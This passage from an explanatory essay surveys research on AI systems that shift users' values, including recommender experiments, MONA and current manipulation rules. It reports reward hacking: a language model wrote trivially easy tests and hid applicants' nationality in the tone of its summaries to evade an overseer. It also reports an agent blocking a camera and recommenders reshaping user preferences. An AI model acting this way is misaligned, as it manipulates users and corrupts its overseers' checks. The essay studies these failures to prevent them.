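The formal definition also subtracts the score of the default action, which is the same for every $a$ and so doesn't affect the choice. In the causal diagram, the method deletes every arrow into Mira's later values from the assistant's actions and from the parts of the world those actions affect. No directed path then runs from a decision through her values to the reward, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on her values.

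A path-specific objective closes a gap in counterfactual reward, which still counted the changed Mira's campaigning in the library example and so scored the outrage plan at 80 and the reports plan at 70. The path-specific objective also calculates her behaviour from her baseline values. The library's chance then stays at 10% under both plans, which is worth 20 to her, so outrage scores −100 + 20 = −80 and reports score 50 + 20 = 70. For this to work, the designer must mark both her zeal for campaigning and her taste in articles as delicate.

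Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval, counterfactual reward and current-reward optimisation all apply the same idea with different baselines. The versions built to prevent reward tampering usually assume that the delicate part is private in Everitt and Hutter's sense, but a person's values are not.

Protecting only values would still leave an incentive to corrupt feedback, as in story F. Suppose the reward is Mira's rating, which equals her value for a piece plus any distortion, and the designer marks only the value as delicate. Changing her values then earns nothing, but flattery still raises her ratings. Over 100 days, corrupting her feedback scores 80, reports score 50 and changing her values scores −100. The designer therefore has to mark the distortion as delicate too.

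A small test world shows how the resulting agent behaves. The agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. Farquhar and colleagues marked the person's position as delicate and calculated rewards as if the person stayed on the path. The short route then earned nothing, and the agent took the long one.

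In another version, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident, and then it took the short way. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, but it averaged 0.9 on a corrected score that deducts 11 for barging. On that score, the agent that never acted at random averaged 1 and the ordinary agent averaged −1. An assistant built this way would not try to give Mira a taste for outrage, but if it gave her one by accident, it would serve the new taste.

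### Changing values by accident

Removing the incentive makes people safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but not under clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced in many different directions. The chatbot persuasion experiments don't test this, because the influence in them was deliberate.

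Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. It uses a simulation by Krueger and colleagues in which 20 recommenders choose among 10 types of article for 10 types of user. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more likely to return. Users also become more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes still more predictable.

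Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it was acceptable for a recommender to earn loyalty through good service. They then selected recommenders on scores that used one of three baselines: users' starting preferences held fixed, preferences as they would develop under random recommendations, or preferences that follow a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic slowly grows stronger. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time.

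But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in the material that would radicalise her. A recommender designed only to interest her would radicalise her, even though its objective did not reward the change.

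In their 2024 paper on dynamic-reward models, Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition of an incentive to influence someone. An objective has such an incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have without the system. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, since it makes no difference to the user with the dangerous interests whether radicalising her served the recommender's objective.

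These path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify them over more than one step without further assumptions. To score an outrage piece, the designer needs the rest of the world to respond to the piece while Mira's values develop as if she had never seen it. The real Mira can't be in both situations, so the designer has to simulate her.

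### Estimating shifts and charging for them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose building that simulation from records of what users chose. They describe a user's preferences at time $t$ and an item of content as lists of numbers, $u_t$ and $x_t$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^{\top} x_t$, which is high when the two lists match. Nobody observes $u_t$, so they assume a rule that links it to behaviour:

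$$P(\text{user picks } x) \;\propto\; P(x \text{ is on offer}) \cdot e^{\beta\, u_t^{\top} x}$$

A larger $\beta$ means the user picks the best match more reliably. A neural network takes a user's history and predicts her next preferences, and training adjusts it until its predictions, passed through this rule, reproduce users' actual choices. The designer can then use the network to predict how an unreleased recommender would change people's preferences.

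Judging those shifts requires a standard. They use two courses that they consider fairly safe: the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, $u_0$, or they develop as they would under random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The recommender then maximises

$$E\Big[\sum_t \big(\,u_t^{\top}x_t \;+\; \nu_1\, u_0^{\top}x_t \;+\; \nu_2\, (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^{\top}x_t\,\big)\Big]$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the safe courses count. An item earns full marks only if the user would also have liked it without the recommender's influence.

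Suppose that random news would not change Mira's values. With both weights at 1, the outrage plan scores 80 − 100 − 100 = −120 over 100 days, and reports score 3 × 50 = 150. But the weights only penalize changing her values and don't forbid it. If both weights equal $\nu$, the totals are $80 - 200\nu$ and $50 + 100\nu$, so the assistant still changes her values when $\nu$ is below 0.1. Over longer periods, this threshold rises towards 1/6.

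Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle. They made users with preferences in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, so that a far-sighted recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences into those regions. The table gives average total scores per user over 1,000 runs, in which the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users instead of on a learned model of them.

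| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender pleased users whose preferences it had changed, but served almost nothing they would originally have liked. The penalty reversed this, but lowered the recommender's score by current preferences by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, which seems to understate it. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. The rise shows that a recommender can learn to stay near the safe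 courses, but doesn't show that users are better off there.

On a real platform, the learned model would have to stand in for the users in both training and the final evaluation. Carroll and colleagues tested this too. For the far-sighted recommender with a penalty, the model estimated 15.15 against a true sum of 15.52. Without a penalty, this recommender did the most damage, and the model's estimate of 7.17 was more than double the true sum of 3.36. A plausible reason is that the unpenalised recommender moved users into states that were rare in the model's data. The model still ranked penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones, which is what a designer would most need from it.

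The method also depends on the assumed rule for how people choose, though its estimates held up in a test with a somewhat wrong rule. But if flattery or nagging changed how Mira's clicks follow from her wants, the model would treat that as a change in her wants. Its estimates wouldn't distinguish story F from story V, although the penalty would apply to both if the model had estimated her original preferences correctly.

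### Eight objectives for a person who changes

The 2024 paper compares eight ways of scoring a system whose user can change. In the table, $R_\theta$ is the person's scores in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of inaction. For every objective except the last, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value of the formula shown.

| Objective | Formula | What it permits | How it fails |
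|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Any change that raises the person's later scores | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Anything the person endorses at the end | It ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Whatever serves the person's first values | It can lock those values in, or change the person in order to serve them |
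| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | Whatever serves the values the person would have had under inaction | It can still change the person, and gives up on improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, with the person's development the same as under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Serving values as they develop without the system | It rules out welcome changes and may leave only inaction |
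| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$, one step at a time | Whatever the person likes now | It permits clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | Whatever a chosen version of the person wants | Someone has to choose the version $\theta^*$, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every $\theta$ scores the policy at least as high as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Changes that no version of the person objects to | It may leave only inaction |

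Final reward comes closest to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. A system with this objective would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even with a one-step horizon.

Natural shifts reward averages the scores that different versions of the person would give, weighting each version by how likely it would have been if the assistant had done nothing. Suppose that without the assistant, Mira would have had a 30% chance of liking outrage pieces by day 50. An outrage piece on that day scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, whatever she actually thinks of such pieces by then. Like counterfactual reward, this objective doesn't reward the assistant for making her easier to please, but it still lets the assistant change her as a means to something else, as with Derek the poet.

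Constrained real-time reward blocks that route as well. Write $\xi^\theta$ for the whole sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. The system may use only policies for which

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Within that limit, it serves the person by her values at each moment. This removes the advantage of making her easier to please, because any plan that does so breaks the constraint. Raising her chance of discovering opera from 5% to 6% would also break it. Cognitive states include beliefs, so even a true report breaks the constraint if it changes how she judges later reports, which would leave a news assistant able to do very little.

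The next table shows what the best policy does for three people from the paper, each starting in their original state. The results for real-time reward assume a horizon of more than two steps.

| Objective | Bob: show conspiracy theories? | Diana: nudge into exercising? | Derek: encourage to become a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
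| Initial reward | No | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | No | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

The columns for Bob and Diana match because their cases contain the same numbers. Any objective that protects Bob without someone first choosing whose values count will also leave Diana inactive. Privileged reward can treat them differently, but only because someone has already decided to go by the values of the original Bob and the energised Diana.

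### A veto for every version of the person

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, tries to allow good influence without deciding which version of a person is right. It first keeps only the policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, which means that

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total utility the person would expect from policy $\pi$ if she judged every step from cognitive state $\theta$. The rule picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

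The rule allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't rank the two careers, and applying it doesn't require putting the cook's and the teacher's preferences on a common scale.

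For Bob it allows nothing. If the system influences him $k$ times in $H$ steps, the original Bob's scores of −100 for influence and +10 for inaction add up to

$$10(H-k) - 100k \;=\; 10H - 110k$$

Inaction gives him $10H$, so the policy passes only if $k = 0$. The influenced Bob would gain from every act of influence, but his gain can't outweigh the uninfluenced Bob's objection. By the same calculation, the trainer can never nudge Diana.

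Inaction always passes this test, because the test only requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction. When two versions of a person disagree about every other policy, inaction is the only one that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers in this position should ask whether to build the system at all.

The number of vetoes also depends on what the system can do. $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, including states that only heavy manipulation would produce. Suppose Mira and the Mira who likes outrage both enjoy in-depth reports. With no assistant as the baseline, the rule allows reports and rejects outrage, which seems right. Now suppose the assistant could, with enough effort, produce a Mira who can't stand long articles. She gets a veto over reports, even though the assistant has no plan to produce her. A system that is better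 at changing people has more possible versions of them to satisfy, so the rule leaves it fewer options.

### Choosing the baseline

Nearly all of these methods require specifying what would have happened without the system, and in all three papers the researchers chose this themselves. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a trustworthy default policy where the designer can simulate one. The 2024 dynamic-reward paper assumes that inaction is always available, but acknowledges that inaction is hard to define in practice. In its clickbait example, the recommender has to show something, so the researchers treat ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

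Carroll and colleagues (2022) would ideally define natural preference change as what happens when a user has access to all content and full control over how she changes. No data exist on such a user, so they substitute random recommendations. But random recommendations also change users' preferences, and in their simulation the shift was in the opposite direction from the one the other recommenders caused. On a real platform, the effect would depend on the catalogue. If most of the available articles were outrage pieces, most random recommendations would be too.

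The choice gets harder when people already use AI systems. Suppose that without the assistant, Mira would use a rival app, which would give her a taste for outrage with probability 0.8. Under natural shifts reward, an outrage piece then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a day, compared with 0.5 for reports if both versions of her like reports equally. The assistant serves outrage because the rival app would probably have made her like it. If the rival app uses Mira's assistant as its own baseline, each company can justify serving outrage by pointing to the other's effect on her.

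A baseline from before Mira used any recommender avoids this, but after years of use nobody knows what she would want today if she had never used one. Her values on the day she signs up are easier to measure, although earlier systems may already have shaped them. Switching the assistant off isn't a neutral baseline either, since losing something she uses every day can also change her.

The company could choose the baseline, but it gains from a lenient one. Mira could choose for herself, ideally before the assistant has influenced her, but she would need to understand the options. A regulator could impose one baseline on every company, which would stop them from citing each other, but an official would then decide what counts as the normal development of a person's tastes. Carroll and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that designers should be especially careful about influence wherever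 inaction is hard to define.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Most of these methods have been through simulations or worked examples only. A newer one that researchers have tried on language models takes a different approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine *myopic optimisation* with *non-myopic approval*. Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow later. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future:

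$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \; r(s_i,a) + E\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } \max_a \; r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

The overseer must judge the action without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues prove from a causal diagram that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a human overseer overestimate a plan.

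MONA was tested on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for passing no longer affected how it wrote the tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

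In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. It didn't do this under MONA, but it did again when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of passing the summary to a fixed copy of the model.

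In a third test, set in a grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but a MONA agent did not.

None of these tests involved value change, because no task contained a person whose wants could shift. The cheating in each resembles feedback corruption, since the agent spoiled a test, a monitor or a sensor. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't fix misbehaviour that pays off in a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply. They mention another 2025 proposal, by Liang and colleagues, that targets flattery by showing overseers simulated outcomes of an answer, but it too is aimed at misleading feedback.

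Like decoupled approval, MONA should in principle stop the assistant from planning ahead to make Mira easier to please, but that depends on what the overseer approves. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer who consults a prediction market could reward hidden cheating without understanding it, because traders would foresee the high score. Likewise, if Mira's overseer asked a good forecaster how highly Mira would rate the next 100 days, the forecaster would answer 80 for outrage and 50 for reports, and the overseer would approve outrage. The overseer has to ask instead what would be good for Mira by some chosen standard, which requires a view about which of her values count.

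Mira could be the overseer herself, but her standards may change along with her tastes. Her reading doesn't affect the values of another overseer, but that person would then be deciding what is good for her.

Training with MONA also excludes strategies that an overseer can't recognise as good. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating by other means.

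## Which changes of values count as tampering

An AI tutor that gives a bored pupil a love of history has changed what the pupil wants. So has an AI therapist that helps a patient stop craving everyone's approval. A rule against all value change would forbid both, along with story V. We can't tell good changes from bad ones by the formal structure of a case, since the same model fits Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise. We need facts about how the change came about, and four seem to matter: whether the person agreed beforehand, whether she approves afterwards, what methods were used to influence her, and whether she can still reconsider.

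### Consent beforehand

The therapist's patient asked for help in caring less about approval, so she consented to the change. Mira ticked a box that let her assistant "personalise" her news, but nobody told her that this could include giving her a taste for outrage. Consent separates these two cases correctly as long as the person must agree to the change itself and not just to the service.

That proviso may be impossible to meet for the biggest changes. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that you can't weigh the choice in the usual way, because you don't know what the new life would be like for you, and because becoming a vampire would change the values you'd use to judge it. She thinks having a first child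 is similar. She suggests deciding based on whether you want to discover who you would become.

Paul's argument is about rational choice, but it also applies to consent. The strongest objection is that people can make an informed choice without knowing an experience from the inside. Someone deciding whether to have a child can look at how similar people fared, and Mira could look at how outrage readers sleep and get on with their families. The objection seems right for facts of this kind, but it doesn't help with the testimony of people who say they love their new lives, because the change they recommend also led them to recommend it.

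Consent can also conflict with what the person later wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. His wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

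Alice did much the same thing when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. But if earlier instructions always take precedence, people can't revise them after learning better. The nobleman might have discovered by fifty that his scheme would ruin the peasants. An assistant holding Alice to her word would need some way to tell whether she had learned something or her resolve had weakened, and her earlier consent doesn't provide one.

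Nor is consent always necessary. The bored pupil is ten, and couldn't have agreed to love history in any sense that matters.

### Endorsement afterwards

All three changes would pass a test of whether the person endorses the change afterwards. The pupil may be grateful at thirty, which seems to count in the tutor's favour, but Alice also ends up satisfied with her diet, and the changed Mira enjoys her outrage pieces.

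Endorsement is weak evidence here because the influence can produce it. Suppose that half of some group of value changes are good by an independent standard, and that 90% of the people with good changes endorse them. If only 20% of the people with bad changes did so, an endorsed change would be good with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

Now suppose the bad influence also makes people content with its results, so that 95% of them endorse it. The probability falls to 0.9/1.85, or about 0.49, which is slightly worse than not asking. A system trained on later satisfaction will tend to push people towards this situation.

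One natural fix is to count people's endorsement only if they know how the change happened. This excludes approval that rests on ignorance, but not approval that rests on the new values, as Mira's does. Excluding every endorsement that the influence helped produce would also exclude the pupil's gratitude, since her education shaped the standards by which she judges it. So an endorsement needs support from something else, such as how the change came about.

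Judging by the earlier values instead is also difficult because, as Parfit points out, some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to only if I still feel like it then. But Bob wants never to see conspiracy material, even if he comes to like it. This gives us a reason to hold a system to Bob's original wish but not to my wish for a swim.

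Yet even unconditional desires seem to stop counting once they are past. In Parfit's example, a man who wanted for years to be a poet, and no longer does, hardly seems to have a reason to write poems now. If past desires never count while present and future ones do, then anyone who changes a person's values only has to wait for the old desires to stop counting. By day 11, Mira's dislike of outrage is a past desire. But Parfit's example is persuasive because the man changed his own mind. It is much less obvious that a desire stops counting when somebody else removed it.

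Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) tries to give every self a say. Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice should take a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He gives past selves some weight because the present self often benefits from their sacrifices. With weight $w$ on the original Mira and $1-w$ on the changed one, a plan is worth

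$$w\,V_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,V_{\text{new}}$$

Over 100 days, the original Mira values the outrage plan at −100. The changed Mira, who judges every day by her new taste, values it at 100. If both value the reports plan at 50, the outrage plan wins only when $w$, the weight given to the original Mira, is below 0.25, so a weight of one third would be enough to protect her.

But the assistant helps to decide who the future self will be. If it could produce a Mira who values each outrage piece at 10, then $V_{\text{new}}$ would be 1,000 and the proposal would favor outrage for any $w$ below about 0.86. The proposal is more attractive for people making their own choices, the case Pettigrew wrote about, because nobody is creating future selves to sway the result. A designer who used it for an AI system could refuse to count selves that the system had produced improperly, but would first need an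 account of what is improper.

### Open reasons and hidden pressure

Perhaps whether a change of values counts as tampering depends on the means used. Suppose a chatbot presents evidence about how farms treat hens and answers a user's objections, and she comes to care about hens. Another chatbot gets the same result by responding coldly whenever she mentions eating eggs. We can clearly distinguish these cases by their means, without deciding whether caring about hens is good.

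Applied strictly, however, a rule that allowed only reasons would condemn many ordinary changes of values. People come to love music by hearing it and their neighbours by living near them. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that values change by automatic as well as effortful routes, and that priming, adaptation, identification with others, keeping oneself consistent, and direct persuasion help them change. Of these, only direct persuasion looks much like giving reasons. Diana's trainer, too, mostly nudges her at the right moment rather than giving her reasons.

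Under a looser version of the rule, an influence passes if it would still work when the person knew about it. Diana's nudges would probably pass, but flattery often wouldn't. Outrage pieces could also pass and still change Mira's tastes. Honest-looking reasons can mislead too, as when a chatbot gives only the true facts that favour one side.

An AI system can also change what someone wants by limiting what she can do. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, a want that shifts to fit the available options through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can have. The robot in the soup-making game gave its partner an adaptive preference for carrying onions by blocking the plates.

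Elster suggests distinguishing adaptation from learning by checking whether the change reverses. Someone who prefers the city only while living there, and the country once she moves back, has adapted, while someone who keeps a preference after trying both has learned something. Under this test, the soup-maker's forced change could look like learning, because she now enjoys carrying onions and may well continue once the robot steps aside.

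The main objection to Elster's account is that everyone's wants adapt, often for the better. A forty-year-old who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and grows to love teaching the piano has done nothing irrational, and her contentment isn't false. The soup-maker's case seems to differ in who closed off the option and why. Age and limited talent ruled out the pianist's career, while the robot blocked the plates to raise its own score. The means of tampering therefore have to include control over a person's options as well as over what she hears.

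### Being able to reconsider

Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts on AI alignment, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor hold back legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on the process, as it does when political philosophers call a government legitimate, so judging it doesn't require deciding whether the new values are better. Ammann's provisional standard is how far the person determined the process herself, including whether she could slow, stop or redirect it.

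Someone who suspects that she is missing something in jazz, and goes to concerts until she loves it, meets this standard. She could have stopped after any concert. Someone who comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure does not meet it. Ammann considers it a mixed case when a recommender fills a person's feed with jazz videos. Nobody coerced this person, but nobody asked them either, and the feed may have made stopping harder.

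The standard would forbid even a harmless pill that permanently made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. It also seems too strict about single decisions. A person with an addiction may sensibly choose a clinic that won't let her leave for two weeks, because she expects to want to. One could reply that she determined the process when she signed up, and that the two weeks end. But that reply relies on consent, which suggests that the ability to reconsider can't by itself settle which changes count as tampering.

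Mira's case is harder for this standard. She can delete the assistant at any time, so in one sense she can always reconsider, but she doesn't because she enjoys what it serves her. The standard protects her only if it requires the *capacity* to reconsider and not just the opportunity. One test is whether she would respond if someone showed her what she wrote about outrage pieces on day 1, or pointed out that she now shouts at her sister. If such things no longer affect her, being able to delete the assistant does little to protect her.

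In a version of Diana's story where she sets up the nudges herself, recognises each one and can switch them off, her case does well on all four criteria. Bob's meets only one, endorsement afterwards. He had refused the conspiracy material in advance, much of it was false, and it led him to distrust anyone who might argue him out of it. The criteria give clear answers when they largely agree, as they do here, but many cases are less clear and require judgement. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about those cases, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone who changes.

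### Values that a question creates

All of this assumes that there was a value to tamper with, and research on constructed preferences casts doubt on that assumption. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the likely small win but put a higher price on the unlikely large one. Slovic and others concluded that people often form a preference when they are asked a question, rather than recalling one they already had, and that the form of the question affects the result.

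If wanting works that way in general, the assistant asked a question and helped create the answer, rather than changing or misreporting values Mira already had. The distinction between stories F and V would not apply, because both require values that existed beforehand.

The challenge succeeds for many small wants. If Mira has never heard any Mongolian folk music, her first rating of it may depend mostly on what came just before. The challenge is much less convincing for a person who has been a vegetarian for twenty years, has given up meals with her family over it, and has asked her friends to stop her if she wavers. She has a commitment that she can betray or that somebody else can undermine. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, followed people over time in four studies and found that when one broad value became more important to someone, compatible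 values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. Answers made up on the spot would probably not show such a pattern over months or years.

That evidence is about broad values such as security or independence, and it doesn't establish that narrower wants are stable. Mira could value honesty all her life and still develop a taste for outrage. People's values may also be stable partly because their environment is, and a persuasive assistant would disrupt that environment.

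A researcher could at least check how firm a want was at the start by asking about it in several different ways. Suppose that Mira's first ratings of outrage pieces run from −1.2 to −0.8, depending on the wording. If her average later rises to +1, it has moved by five times the spread between wordings, and it is fair to say that something changed. If her first ratings of Mongolian folk music run from −1 to +1, a later +0.5 doesn't show a change, because it falls within that range.

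How a value forms matters even when the person had no earlier value for it to replace. A tutor who gives a pupil her first opinions about history can't go against earlier ones, but can still influence her through open reasons or ridicule. In such cases, whether the influence counts as tampering depends mostly on the means used and the person's chance to reconsider, and little on a comparison of her values before and after.

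### Current rules on manipulation

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules without settling these questions. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

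The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) allow lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They also note that a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it, because it may learn manipulative techniques in training. This point is relevant to an assistant like Mira's, whose designers never told it to change her.

Even so, the Act would probably not cover story V. Outrage pieces are ordinary journalism, and it is hard to argue that reading worse news significantly harms one reader. By day 30 she also chooses the pieces knowingly. The Act does use a kind of baseline, since it compares her decision with the one she would otherwise have made, but it doesn't make the same comparison for what she wants.

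OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selective emphasis. OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is central to autonomy and identity, and it says the assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". But if a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change her mind, the model should try, so the rule amounts to a test of whether the user consented.

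The rule on steering has a gap for products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Their developers may have the models argue one side of a political question, and OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know this. In ChatGPT, OpenAI forbids third-party customisation that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Both descriptions refer to other small edits, but neither mentions a change to the rule on steering.

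It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule covers behaviour that a model learned from ratings. The rule bans selective emphasis when it serves an agenda, but an assistant that shows people outrageous content because doing so earned reward need not have an agenda in any familiar sense.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, comes closer to the criteria above. It tells Claude to influence beliefs and actions only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It treats influence as suspect if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to discover it. It also accepts a user's reliance on Claude more readily if the user would endorse it on reflection. The last two tests have the same weakness as endorsement afterwards. Mira would be upset on day 1 to learn what the assistant was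 doing, but by day 30 she might not mind. Anthropic wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models, and concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for it. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Reaching the threshold is meant to trigger further safety measures, but it doesn't determine how an assistant should treat an individual user.

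| Rule | Means | Resulting behaviour | Change of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | A harmful decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Not covered as such |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Steering in pursuit of the model's own agenda | No separate test | Protects the forming of opinions, with no test for changed wants |
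| Anthropic's constitution | Techniques that exploit weaknesses or bypass reasoning | No separate test | Only indirectly, through what the person would endorse on reflection |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Manipulative capability | Large changes in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | Not covered as such |

The emphasis on means is understandable, because an investigator can find a lie or a threat in a transcript. A regulator enforcing a rule on values would need to know what users wanted before they started using a system, and none of these four texts requires a company to find out.
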